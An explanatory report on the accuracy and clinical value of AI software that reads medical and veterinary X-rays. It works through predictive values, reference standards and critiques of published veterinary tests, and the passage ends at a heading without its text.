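# Whether AI reading of X-rays and other images is worth its cost to medical and veterinary clinics

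## What an AI read is, and how to tell whether one helps

An AI read is a judgement by software about what an X-ray, a mammogram or a CT scan (a set of cross-sectional X-ray pictures) shows. It can be as short as the word "normal" or as long as a one-page report. Hospitals and imaging centres use such software on human patients, and veterinary clinics use it on X-rays of dogs and cats.

The market for AI reads in human medicine is large. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 1,000 AI algorithms, over three quarters of them for radiology. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology devices in 2025 alone. An accurate read can still be worth nothing to the clinic that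 paid for it if the person looking at the image would have reached the same answer unaided. To judge whether a read helps, a clinic therefore needs to know what the software does and who would have read the image without it.

### What a clinic buys

Detection software marks the image. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) describes such products as directing the clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example, a program that finds suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and shows where they are. Diagnostic software has a narrower job, such as scoring how suspicious a lump looks after someone has found it. Carey reports that the FDA treats detection and diagnosis as distinct because the methods for testing a detector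 differ from those for testing a program that scores a finding the user has picked out.

A triage tool changes the order in which a radiologist reads examinations. Under the definition in FDA's *Product Classification*, it may flag or prioritise urgent examinations but may not pass on anything else from its analysis. The radiologist still reads every examination, so the only possible benefit is a shorter wait. If the tool misses an urgent case, the radiologist still reads it, but somewhat later than without the tool, because the flagged cases have moved ahead of it.

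When software is used as a "second reader", the clinician reads the image first, then opens the AI read and looks again wherever the two disagree. Vetology, which sells reads to veterinary clinics, recommends that its customers work in this order. In breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, software can also replace one of them.

Draft-report software writes the text of the report. Harrison.ai's version uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history to write a draft, which a radiologist edits and approves. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the product as investigational and not yet cleared. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reported that Aidoc was working on preliminary reports covering more than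 100 findings. Veterinary clinics can already buy similar software. Vetology's product returns findings, conclusions and recommendations within minutes, and a radiologist looks at the X-rays if the clinic asks for one.

Apart from what the software returns, AI reads differ in how much work they leave to a human. *First, do no harm* (Cohen and Gordon, 2022), a review of the ethics and law of veterinary imaging AI, adapts a scale from the Canadian Association of Radiologists. It runs from 0, where a veterinarian does everything, to 5, where the software handles every kind of question alone. At level 2 the software makes the main read and a veterinarian checks it. At level 3 the veterinarian checks only positive or inconclusive reads, so nobody reviews the normal ones. The review's scheme puts liability on the veterinarian at level 2, divides it at level 3 and shifts it to the AI at level 4.

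A clinic can move from level 2 to level 3 without changing any settings if a busy practitioner stops opening the images that the AI reads as normal. In human medicine, the step is formal. The company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screens without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

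### How developers train the software

The usual design is a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through a stack of filters. Heinlein (2026), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, describes early filters that detect outlines, later ones that identify orientation and body cavity, and deeper ones that respond to particular organs. Developers train the network on images that people have already labelled, for example as showing a chest with or without a nodule. They adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible, then test it on new images.

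Ryan Appleby, a veterinary radiologist at the Ontario Veterinary College, warns in the American Animal Hospital Association's *AI radiology tools in vet med* that any overlap between training and test images inflates the score, because the software has in effect already been given the answers. He adds that a poor mix of positive and negative cases can push the figures up or down.

The labels on training images can come from one radiologist's report, the agreement of several radiologists, or a tissue sample examined under a microscope. These sources are not equally reliable, and Cohen and Gordon argue that fuller records give better grounds for confidence. The number of training images also varies. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* (Rubini, Di Via and colleagues, 2025) compares human and veterinary work, and cites a program for human chests that its developers trained on 146,717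 X-rays from 108,053 patients. Its veterinary examples range from a database of 792 images, for one enlarged heart chamber, to about 2.5 million images for a broad model. Rubini and colleagues consider veterinary datasets generally smaller and the patients more varied, because a bulldog's chest, for example, looks quite different from a greyhound's.

The network typically produces a probability for each condition, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the software reports a finding. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. An accuracy figure therefore describes a product at a particular cut-off, on a particular set of patients.

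### Who reads the image without AI

In a hospital, the usual reader is a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images. Five radiology societies, in their 2024 statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, treat AI as a potential aid to radiologists, which they consider more realistic than a replacement. The hospital therefore needs to know whether a radiologist does better, or gets through more work, with the software than without it. Emergency departments are a partial exception, because doctors there often interpret chest X-rays with little chance to reach the radiologist on call. Rubini and colleagues cite rates of discrepant interpretation from 0.3% to 17%.

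Most veterinary practices have no radiologist on site, so the general practitioner who examined the animal also reads its X-ray. Cohen and Gordon consider specialist review of every image best practice, but it is not the standard of care (the minimum the law expects of a competent veterinarian), and there are too few specialists to make it so. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation*, put the combined membership of the American and European specialist bodies at fewer than 2,000.

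A practitioner who wants an expert opinion can pay for teleradiology, in which a remote specialist reads the images. Vetology, which sells this service alongside its software, quotes two hours for an urgent report and 24 hours for a routine one. A veterinary clinic should therefore compare an AI read with what it would otherwise have used for that animal, either the practitioner's own reading or the specialist's report. Software that improves on the unaided practitioner may still fall well short of the specialist. The accuracy of unaided practitioners is not well established. Rubini and colleagues found that researchers have not studied reading errors in veterinary radiology thoroughly, whereas in human chest radiography they put the error rate below 15%.

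The two markets also face different legal requirements. In the United States, software that interprets human images counts as a medical device and needs clearance before sale. In April 2026, the FDA declined to relax this requirement for several types of radiology software. Veterinary software needs no approval before sale in North America, and the FDA makes manufacturers responsible for ensuring that their animal devices are safe and effective.

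### A hundred vomiting dogs

Suppose a clinic X-rays 100 vomiting dogs. Twenty have an obstructed bowel, and 80 are vomiting for some other reason. Software reads all 100 X-rays. Its *sensitivity*, the share of obstructed dogs that it flags, is 70%. Its *specificity*, the share of unobstructed dogs that it does not flag, is 90%.

The software finds 14 of the 20 obstructions and misses 6. It correctly reads 72 of the other 80 dogs as normal and wrongly flags 8. This gives the clinic 22 positive reads and 78 "normal" ones.

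Sensitivity is calculated from dogs whose diagnosis is already known, so a veterinarian with an undiagnosed dog cannot use it directly to judge how far to trust a read. The veterinarian needs the *predictive value*, which is the share of positive or "normal" reads that are right. Of the 22 positive reads, 14 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 64%. Of the 78 "normal" reads, 72 are right, which gives a negative predictive value of 92.3%. The other 6 (7.7%) belong to dogs with a blocked gut. A "normal" read therefore lowers a dog's chance of obstruction from one in five to one in thirteen, which is still not negligible for a condition that can kill.

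Seventy per cent is not a harsh assumption for sensitivity. *Pilot study*, an external test of six commercial veterinary services on dog abdomens from general practice, found sensitivities for small intestinal obstruction between 23% and 69%. Vetology's *Full Metrics by Condition*, the vendor's own list, gives 71.8% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity for mineral or metal material in a dog's small intestine, only one possible cause of obstruction. Obstruction is not easy for people to diagnose on X-rays either. The introduction to *Use of computed tomography (CT) for the diagnosis of mechanical gastrointestinal obstruction* cites earlier work in which vets compared the width of the bowel with the size of a vertebra, a method with a sensitivity of 54% to 91.7% and a specificity of 41.7% to 66%.

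Vendors often advertise plain accuracy, the share of all reads that are right, which is 86 out of 100 in the example. But a program that printed "normal" for every dog would score 80 and find no obstructions. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this. On this measure, the example software scores 80%, and the program that always prints "normal" scores 50%, as a coin toss would.

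Heinlein works through a test of Vetology's software on lung nodules and masses in dogs. The software found 31 of 56 affected dogs (55.4%) and was right about 30 of 32 normal ones (93.75%). Plain accuracy was 69.3%. Balanced accuracy was higher, at 74.6%, because the test set had more affected dogs than normal ones and the software did worse on the affected dogs.

All these figures depend on knowing which dogs really had a blocked bowel. Testers check the software's answers against a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as correct. The best reference standard for a blocked bowel is surgery. *Is radiography or ultrasonography superior at detecting intestinal obstructions in dogs* summarises a test on 20 dogs in which surgeons explored the abdomen within 24 hours of the imaging. For dogs that go home without surgery, testers have to rely on follow-up or on a specialist's opinion of the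 same X-ray.

Judging software against a specialist's opinion can mislead, because the software is marked right when it repeats the specialist's mistake and wrong when it spots something the specialist missed. Rubini and colleagues report that radiologists detect fluid around the lungs with 67% to 92% accuracy. They also compare two tests of Vetology's software. It was 88.7% accurate for fluid around the lungs when judged against radiologists' readings, and 69.3% accurate for nodules and masses when judged against CT. They suggest that the stricter standard, CT, may explain the drop, but the two tests also looked for different things, so the size of that effect is unknown.

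### The same accuracy in a screening programme

If 10,000 people come for cancer screening and 60 of them have cancer, software with the same sensitivity and specificity finds 42 cancers and misses 18. It also raises 994 false alarms, one for every ten of the 9,940 people without cancer.

| | Vomiting dogs | Screened people |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 10,000 |
| Have the condition | 20 | 60 |
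| Found | 14 | 42 |
| Missed | 6 | 18 |
| False alarms | 8 | 994 |
| Correctly called normal | 72 | 8,946 |
| Positive reads that are right | 14 of 22 (64%) | 42 of 1,036 (4%) |
| "Normal" reads that are wrong | 6 of 78 (7.7%) | 18 of 8,964 (0.2%) |

Only about 4% of the positive reads are correct, against 64% among the dogs, and the difference comes entirely from how rare the disease is. Healthy people outnumber the sick by 166 to one, so even a modest error rate among the healthy would leave the programme to sort through roughly 24 false alarms for each cancer the software found.

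Of the "normal" reads, 99.8% are right, but a high negative predictive value is easy to reach when a disease is rare. A program that labeled all 10,000 people "normal" would be right 99.4% of the time. The 18 missed cancers are still 30% of all the cancers present, and some will surface as interval cancers before the next screening round.

The same effect makes predictive values differ between veterinary clinics, so a clinic cannot apply a value measured on another clinic's patients to its own. *Utility of diagnostic tests in vomiting dogs* (Holzmann, Werner and colleagues, 2023) followed 99 vomiting dogs that came to a university emergency service in Munich. Six had a blockage, caused by foreign bodies in three dogs, impacted contents in the last part of the small bowel in two, and adhesions in one. If 6 dogs in 100 are obstructed instead of 20, the example software's positive reads are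 right only 31% of the time, and about 2% of its "normal" reads are wrong.

Vetology's commercial program, described by Rubini and colleagues, is better software but shows the same pattern. In a test on 481 dog chest X-rays, it detected fluid in the lungs from heart failure with a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. Its negative reads were right 99% of the time, but only 56% of its positive reads were right. These figures are consistent with about one dog in ten having the condition.

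### From accuracy to a better decision

A correct read helps the patient only if somebody acts on it. Imaging researchers have long ranked evidence by how far it goes beyond technical performance to effects on patients and society. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) use a six-level version of a 1991 scale in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Level 1 covers whether the software works technically, level 2 how accurate it is alone, and level 3 whether clinicians make better diagnoses with it. Level 4 covers changes in treatment or follow-up, level 5 changes in illness, survival or quality of life, and level 6 the balance of costs and benefits for society. In their latest count of papers on software certified for sale in Europe, only about 24% dealt with level 3 or above.

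US rules require level 3 evidence for at least one type of product. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* requires the maker to show that the software improves the performance of the people who read images with it, and leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician. Evidence that those decisions lead to better outcomes for patients belongs to a higher level.

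Much of the apparent benefit can disappear between level 2 and level 3. Suppose the veterinarian reading alone would have found 12 of the 20 obstructions, and the software finds 14. The software could add as few as two new dogs, if its 14 include all 12 of the veterinarian's, or as many as eight, if it catches every dog the veterinarian missed. The number can't be worked out from standalone accuracy. Two readers help each other far more when they make different mistakes. The veterinarian also has to believe the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own better evidence, makes overruling it harder.

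Some images can add little to a diagnosis, however well they are read. In the Munich series, X-rays supplied the diagnosis in 3 of the 99 dogs and helped with it in 5 more. In 87, the vets would have reached the same diagnosis without them, and in 4 the X-rays conflicted with the diagnosis or hindered it. An emergency clinician without specialist certification in radiology read the X-rays, so a specialist or a good program might have found more in them. In one dog, the clinician judged an obstructing foreign body to be non-obstructing, and a correct second read could have mattered a great deal. For most of the other dogs, even a flawless read would probably have only confirmed what the examination and other tests already showed, and the owner would have paid for it.

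A read can also change a decision for the worse. Each of the eight false alarms in the dog example leads at best to an ultrasound scan and at worst to an operation on a healthy gut. Cohen and Gordon point to a danger that does not arise in human medicine. An owner who hears that the X-ray shows cancer in the lungs may choose euthanasia, often at that same visit, and then no later test will reveal the mistake. In people, a false alarm usually leads to another test. According to Carey's account of the FDA's April 2026 decision, the agency observed that a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether a positive read on a screening mammogram is a false alarm.

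### False reassurance

A wrong "normal" does harm only if it leads the clinician to stop looking for a problem, which is called *false reassurance*. Vets usually start with X-rays when they suspect a bowel obstruction, and they disagree about whether to go on to ultrasound or CT when the X-rays are unclear. The software's "normal" arrives while the vet is making that decision. An untreated obstruction can cut off the blood supply to the bowel wall, which may then die and leak, with a risk of septic peritonitis and death.

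Assuming for simplicity that ultrasound reveals every obstruction, a clinic that scans all 100 dogs in the earlier example finds all 20 obstructions. If it scans only the 22 dogs with positive reads, it saves 78 scans but sends six dogs home with a blocked gut, or one missed obstruction for every 13 scans saved. Scanning only the positives makes sense only if missing an obstruction is less bad than 13 unnecessary scans, which is hard to believe of a surgical emergency. At the Munich rate of 6 obstructions per 100 dogs, the software would save 48 scans for each obstruction missed, and a clinic short of equipment or time might consider it.

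Scans miss things too. Ultrasound showed no sign of obstruction in one of the three Munich dogs with a blocking foreign body. Few clinics would have scanned every dog, so counting all six wrong "normals" overstates the harm. The count should include only dogs that would have had a further test and a correct diagnosis if the software had not called them normal.

Suppose that without AI, the veterinarian would have scanned the dogs that looked most ill, including four of the six obstructed dogs that the software misses. Suppose also that the software flags three obstructed dogs that the veterinarian would have sent home. If the clinic cancels the scan after a "normal" read, it loses four diagnoses and gains three. If the veterinarian still scans every dog that looks worrying, the clinic gains three and loses none. The software is equally accurate in both cases, and the results differ only because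 of how the clinic handles a "normal" read.

The same is true of screening, where the further test is often a second reader. If a radiologist would have caught 10 of the 18 cancers that the software misses, then replacing that radiologist's reading with the software's "normal" result loses 10 diagnoses. The net effect also depends on how many cancers the software finds that the radiologist would have missed.

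A clinic may never learn that it has lost these cases. The FDA disagreed with the claim in Harrison.ai's petition that radiologists readily notice the software's errors. It said that an individual patient's true condition may not become clear until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. Cohen and Gordon note that veterinary practice often has little or no follow-up. A dog sent home after a wrong "normal" read may come back two days later in shock, but its owner may instead take it to another clinic, leaving the first clinic with no reason to doubt the read.

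## Tests of veterinary X-ray software on stored images

A clinic seldom finds out which of its AI reads were wrong, so most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from stored images. Researchers run X-rays from past cases through the software and check its answers. These tests are cheap, and no animal's treatment depends on them. But the score depends heavily on which images the researchers choose and what they accept as the right answer. Two much-discussed veterinary tests reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2025, one team found that a widely used program performed almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist. In 2026, another found that none of six commercial services was suitable for clinical use.

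### Eleven radiologists and one program

The favourable result comes from *Comparison of radiological interpretation*, by Ndiaye and colleagues. They drew 50 examinations at random from a hospital's image archive, 40 of dogs and 10 of cats. Of these, 23 showed the chest, 26 showed bones and joints, and 11 showed the whole abdomen, with some overlap. In July 2022 they ran all 50 through SignalRAY, a program from SignalPET. The paper reports that more than 2,300 clinics worldwide use the program, including roughly 5% of practices in the United States.

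Eleven board-certified veterinary radiologists read the same images, each covering about half of the examinations. They were given the animal's age, breed, sex and a short history, and they wrote reports in their usual style. The software had only the images and returned "normal" or "abnormal" for each finding on its list, so the researchers converted the radiologists' reports into the same categories. If a radiologist did not mention something another observer had noted, the researchers assumed the radiologist considered it normal. The exercise produced 16,434 judgements.

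Ndiaye and colleagues used the vote of everyone who had judged a finding as the reference standard, counting ties as abnormal. By that standard, 84% of the findings were normal. The table gives scores for the software and three of the radiologists. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
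|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with the highest accuracy | 91.0% | 77.9% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| SignalPET's software | 90.2% | 68.8% | 94.4% | 81.6% |
| Radiologist with the median accuracy | 87.5% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| Radiologist with the lowest accuracy | 82.2% | 94.8% | 79.8% | 87.3% |
| Calling everything normal | 84% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The software ranked second of twelve on plain accuracy, and the difference between it and the top radiologist was not statistically significant. Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that it "performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist". They said it was better at confirming normal findings than at detecting abnormal ones, and would probably complement human experts rather than replace them.

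Normal findings outnumbered abnormal ones by five to one, so an observer who called every finding normal would have been 84% accurate. The radiologist ranked last on accuracy scored lower than that, despite finding almost 95% of the abnormalities. On balanced accuracy, that radiologist rises to second place, and the software drops from second to eleventh, ahead of only one radiologist.

Which ranking matters more depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In 100 findings with this mix, the software would miss about five of the 16 abnormalities and raise about five false alarms. A radiologist with the median sensitivity and specificity would miss about three and raise about ten. Some of those ten would be remarks about insignificant abnormalities, which the researchers counted as calls of "abnormal". The software's lower number of false alarms would suit a busy clinic if the two extra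 misses were old bony spurs, but not if one of them were a lung tumour.

Ndiaye and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which the observers disagreed. On the most contested ones, the software scored 70.1% and the median radiologist 65.0%, largely because the radiologists disagreed so much among themselves. Ndiaye and colleagues had expected the software to do worse than the median radiologist, because human judgement might adapt better to such findings. But about 75% of the contested findings were normal by the vote, so a program that called them all normal would have scored higher than the software.

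The software's results are more concerning for findings on which most observers agreed. It was more accurate than any radiologist, at 92.7%, but detected only 57.8% of the abnormalities. Every radiologist who had any such abnormalities to find detected at least 84.8% of them. Ndiaye and colleagues suggested that clinics might use AI to screen X-rays they expect to be straightforward, but in those cases the software fell furthest behind the radiologists in detecting abnormalities.

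### The dispute over the right answer

Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) published a commentary on the test under the same title. Its four authors include Ryan Appleby, the Ontario radiologist who has warned about overlap between training and test images. They object first that the software's own reading counted as a vote in deciding the right answers. If the software and two of five radiologists call a finding abnormal, the vote is tied at three to three. A tie counts as abnormal, so the software is scored as right. If only the radiologists voted, the result would be three to two for "normal", and the software would be scored as wrong.

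This flaw inflates everyone's score, but it probably did little to raise the software above the radiologists, because each radiologist also had a vote on the findings he or she had judged. One vote can change the result only when the others are closely split, and all observers agreed on 47% of the findings.

A vote among observers, with or without the software, also does not establish whether the animal was ill. Joslyn and colleagues point out that nobody checked the answers against surgery, pathology or the later course of the illness. Ndiaye and colleagues acknowledge that the consensus may sometimes be wrong, especially on contested findings.

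The commentary's statistical objection is harder to dismiss. The 16,434 judgements come from only 50 examinations. Readings of the same X-ray tend to be wrong together, for instance when the image is blurred, and each radiologist's habits affect all of his or her readings. The significance test that Ndiaye and colleagues used treats each judgement as independent, so it makes differences look more certain than they are. This weakens their claim that the software was more accurate than the median radiologist. It also weakens the evidence that most radiologists were more sensitive than the software, although those gaps were much wider.

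The lack of a significant difference between the software and the best radiologist does not show that they were equally good, because a test with only 50 examinations can easily miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers normally decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then collect enough cases to rule out anything larger.

Joslyn and colleagues also question how the researchers scored the written reports. Radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter to the patient, but the scoring rule counted an unimportant change as "missed" if a radiologist left it out and most of the others mentioned it. The software returned an answer for every finding on its list, so it could not lose marks for leaving one out. The radiologists' reports could also include possible diagnoses, which the software did not offer, but these earned no marks.

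Ndiaye and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their paper, they anticipate the defence that software improves, so results from July 2022 set a minimum for what clinics can buy now. SignalPET has changed its product. In Science Times' *SignalPET 360°* (2025), the company's director of radiology, Eric van Eerde, describes the earlier version as limited to 66 conditions and unable to take the patient's history into account. These changes do not necessarily mean that the newer version finds more of the abnormalities. SignalPET updates the software continuously without version numbers, so a clinic cannot easily tell how its product relates to the one the researchers tested.

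### Six services and 53 dogs

Three of the commentary's authors also belonged to a team at Murdoch University in Australia that tried to avoid these problems. For *Pilot study*, the team collected abdominal X-rays of 53 dogs from general practices, where most customers for such software work. Each dog's diagnosis had been confirmed by surgery, a post-mortem examination, CT, ultrasound, a cell sample or the response to treatment, so none rested on the X-ray alone. Between September and December 2024 the team sent the images to six commercial services, which rejected a few submissions and returned 307 of a possible 318 reads.

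The first comparison measured only whether each service could tell dogs with disease from dogs without. Average accuracy ranged from 70% to 90%, but a program that called every dog abnormal would have scored 96%, because 51 of the 53 dogs had disease. The SignalPET test had the opposite problem, since a program that called everything normal would have scored well.

The test included only two healthy dogs, so balanced accuracy, which ranged from 60% to 65%, does not make the comparison reliable. A service's specificity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the result for one healthy dog changes balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. The test therefore provides almost no information about false alarms in healthy dogs.

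The results for individual findings are more useful, because a dog with one disease can still be normal in other respects. The sensitivity of the six services ranged from 28% to 78%. Their positive predictive value ranged from 25% to 54%, so even the service with the highest value was wrong about nearly half of the abnormalities it reported. By comparison, the figures published by Ndiaye and colleagues imply that about 70% of the software's "abnormal" calls in their test agreed with the vote.

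The Murdoch team also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of all four possible outcomes and is less easily flattered by an uneven mix of cases. The calculation multiplies the correct positive reads by the correct negative ones, subtracts the product of the two kinds of error, and divides by the square root of the product of four totals: positive reads, negative reads, affected animals and unaffected animals. A perfect reader scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. For the imaginary software that read 100 vomiting dogs, with its 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the coefficient is

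(14 × 72 − 8 × 6) ÷ √(22 × 78 × 20 × 80) = 0.58.

The six real services had coefficients between 0.16 and 0.45 on individual findings, and between −0.08 and 0.43 on whether a dog was ill at all. The −0.08 is hard to reconcile with the balanced accuracy of at least 60%, because any single set of reads with a balanced accuracy above 50% has a positive coefficient. The team may have averaged the two measures differently, which is another reason to give more weight to the individual findings.

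The six services' sensitivity for obstruction of the small intestine ranged from 23% to 69%. If 13 of the dogs had obstructions, for example, the weakest service found three and the strongest found nine, and one dog more or less would change a service's sensitivity by about 8 percentage points. The ranking could easily change in a larger test. Chance alone is much less likely to explain why the services missed so many obstructions, because even the best missed about three in ten.

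One of the missed cases was a dog that had swallowed a river stone. VIN News Service's *Veterinary AI radiology tools scrutinized in new study* (2026) reports that the stone had lodged in the small intestine and that the team sent two X-rays of the abdomen to the six services. Asteris' *Vet AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026) reports that the stone was plainly visible in both images as an oval object. Two services called the examination normal, and a third called it abnormal without identifying the obstruction. Asteris sells software for storing images and sending them to human specialists, so it has a commercial reason to choose a striking failure. Still, stone is much denser than the tissue around it, so this should have been one of the easier obstructions to see.

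The vague "abnormal" read would probably have done less harm than the two wrong "normal" reads, because it gave the veterinarian a reason to look again. But it missed the obstruction, and it would still have counted as a success in the team's main comparison of sick and healthy dogs.

According to Asteris, the companies respond that their tools are meant to help veterinarians make decisions, not to remove radiologists from the process. That is a fair point about how clinics should use the software, but it does not explain why the software missed the obstructions. Veterinarians who need help reading an X-ray are also the least likely to notice when the software is wrong.

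The test included only two healthy dogs, and it has other limits. The team chose cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and dogs that reach surgery or CT are not typical of the dogs that a practice X-rays. Meomartino, Costanza and colleagues describe the true prevalence of obstruction by swallowed objects as controversial, so a clinic could not work out from even a precise sensitivity how often to expect a wrong "normal". The software is also two years old. Joslyn also has a business interest, since The Vet Vault's *AI Radiology for Vets* (2025), a podcast for veterinarians, introduces the Murdoch radiologist as a "Vedi entrepreneur".

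It would help to know how many of the same obstructions a general practitioner would have found. *Does measurement of small intestinal diameter increase diagnostic accuracy of radiography* (2013) tested whether comparing bowel width with vertebra size helps people read X-rays. At the chosen cut-off, sensitivity and specificity were both 66%, and the measurement did not make observers more accurate, whatever their experience. The best of the six services did about as well, but on different dogs. Vetology reports that radiologists who read images independently agreed closely about small intestinal obstruction. Their agreement does not prove that they were right, but it suggests that specialists see something consistent in these X-rays that most of the services missed.

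*Pilot study* concluded that none of the six services appeared suitable for clinical use in their current form. The figures support that conclusion for a clinic that wants to rule out an obstruction. They are less relevant to a clinic that scans every dog it is worried about anyway and only wants a second look at the X-ray.

### Positioning and the number of views

In general practice, an X-ray may be flawed because a nervous dog lies at an angle or a nurse sets the exposure too low. Joslyn and colleagues raised this as a reason to doubt the SignalPET test, whose images probably came from a teaching hospital with careful technique. The Murdoch team then measured the effect of such faults in the same 53 dogs. Ma, Faulkner and colleagues reported the work in *Effect of Radiographic Technique in Abdominal Radiography* at a European congress in September 2025. A board-certified radiologist had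 checked each examination for faults such as a rotated patient, poor exposure or bad framing, and found that 37 examinations had at least one.

| | Examinations | Matthews coefficient | Balanced accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technical fault | 16 | 0.32 | 67% | 17% |
| At least one fault | 37 | 0.27 | 66% | 19% |
| Two views | 5 | 0.42 | 74% | 16% |
| Three views | 48 | 0.27 | 65% | 19% |

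The services did slightly worse on the faulty images, but the team says larger studies are needed to show whether the difference is real. The difference is too small to explain why the six services did so much worse than SignalPET's software had in the earlier test, and their performance was low to moderate even on the 16 examinations without a fault. The type of case and the stricter reference standard probably matter more. Only 11 of the 50 examinations in the SignalPET test included the whole abdomen, compared with all 53 at Murdoch.

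A clinic can reduce technical faults in its X-rays whether or not it pays for AI to read them. Banzato, Wodzinski and colleagues (2023), in *An AI-based algorithm for the automatic evaluation of image quality*, trained software on chest X-rays from three Italian clinics to recognise rotation, wrong exposure, badly placed limbs or neck, blur and missing edges. A warning about these faults is most useful while the dog is still on the table and the clinic can retake the X-ray.

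Surprisingly, the services did worse with three views than with two, although veterinarians take the third to get more information. According to Asteris, the Murdoch study's lead author explains that most systems read each image in isolation, so each additional image creates another chance of contradictory results. If software wrongly flags 5% of normal images and calls an animal abnormal whenever any one image looks abnormal, it will raise a false alarm in about 10% of normal animals with two views and 14% with three, assuming that the errors are independent. The third view also gives the software another chance to find a real abnormality, so the overall effect could be better or worse. A radiologist, by contrast, can use the third view to resolve a doubt left by the other two.

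However, only five dogs had two views, and one or two easy cases among them could have produced the whole difference between the two-view and three-view groups. Veterinarians may also have taken the third view more often when the first two were puzzling, which would have put the harder cases in the three-view group. This evidence is too weak to justify dropping a view, particularly since a practice's own veterinarian reads the images too.

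### Tests of a single condition

Software has scored much better when tested on a single chest condition. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for the detection of confirmed pleural effusion* (2022), Müller, Solano and Tsunemi at Tufts University in Massachusetts tested Vetology's program on dogs with and without fluid around the lungs. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence to the veterinary radiologist's diagnosis* (2022), Kim, Fischetti and colleagues at the Animal Medical Center in New York tested the same company's program for fluid inside the lungs caused by heart failure (cardiogenic pulmonary oedema). More recently, Ellingsberg, Solano and Hicks tested an AI program on dogs and cats with confirmed heart disease. The table also includes the earlier test of Vetology's program on lung nodules and masses.

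| Condition | Affected | Unaffected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, dogs | 41 | about 20 | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| Fluid in the lungs from heart failure, dogs | 46 | 435 | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Nodules and masses in the lungs, dogs | 56 | 32 | 55.4% | 93.8% |
| Heart failure, dogs | 54 | 20 | 87.0% | 80% |
| Heart failure, cats | 51 | 20 | 9.8% | 95% |

About two thirds of the dogs in the Tufts test had fluid around the lungs, a far higher share than a practice would see. If one dog in ten had it, only about a third of the positive reads would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Rubini and colleagues describe the reference standard as radiologists' readings, but the paper's title refers to confirmed effusion, so the standard may have been stronger.

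The New York test comes closer to ordinary use. Kim and colleagues took 500 consecutive chest examinations that the emergency department made at night, when no radiologist was available, between January and June 2020. They did not select clear-cut cases, and the share of dogs with the condition was close to what they expected from the hospital's records. The software took less than two and a half minutes on average to produce a report, fast enough to affect the treatment of a dog struggling to breathe.

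Of the 75 dogs that the software flagged, the radiologist judged that 42 had heart failure and 33 did not. Seventeen of those 33 had chests that looked normal, but many of the others had a different problem that needed attention, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. The odds that the software and the radiologist disagreed rose by about 13% with each additional year of a dog's age. Kim and colleagues suggest that the software may have misread normal age-related changes in the lungs. Heart failure mostly affects older dogs, so the software is least reliable for the dogs on which a veterinarian would most want to use it.

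The calculation left out 19 of the 500 examinations. In 12, the software could not crop the images and a company technician had to do it. In the other seven, the server failed. Three of the 19 dogs had the condition. If a clinic counts those three as missed because the software did not read them automatically, sensitivity falls from 91% to 86%.

The reference standard was the opinion of one radiologist, who was also an author. The data scientist who ran the basic statistics worked for Vetology. The radiologist read the images without seeing the software's report, which reduces the chance of bias. But nobody checked the radiologist's readings against a heart scan, so the test measures how well the software agrees with a skilled reader more than how well it detects disease.

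Ellingsberg and colleagues set a harder test. Their controls had confirmed heart disease that had not yet led to failure, so their X-rays could resemble those of the animals in failure. A veterinarian has to judge whether heart disease has led to failure when deciding how to treat a dog with a known heart murmur and a cough. The abstract reports 105 animals in failure and 40 controls, with dogs and cats combined. Its percentages fit correct reads for 47 of 54 dogs in failure but only 5 of 51 cats.

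The result for cats is odd because the software detected the signs of heart failure but usually failed to conclude that they added up to it. Its sensitivity in cats was 96% for an enlarged heart, 96% for a hazy pattern in the lungs and 94% for changes in the blood vessels, similar to its results in dogs and to those of radiologists. A veterinarian who read the list of findings would have had most of what was needed for the diagnosis, but one who read only the conclusion would have been misled nine times out of ten.

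The test gives no evidence that body shape was the obstacle in either species, since the software recognised the individual signs about equally well in cats and dogs. In cats, it lacked a working rule for combining those signs. Rubini and colleagues expect cats to be easier for AI than dogs because cats' chests vary less from breed to breed, but more uniform anatomy would not supply that rule. The developer might be able to fix the rule without retraining the parts of the program that detect the signs.

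### Why narrow tasks score higher

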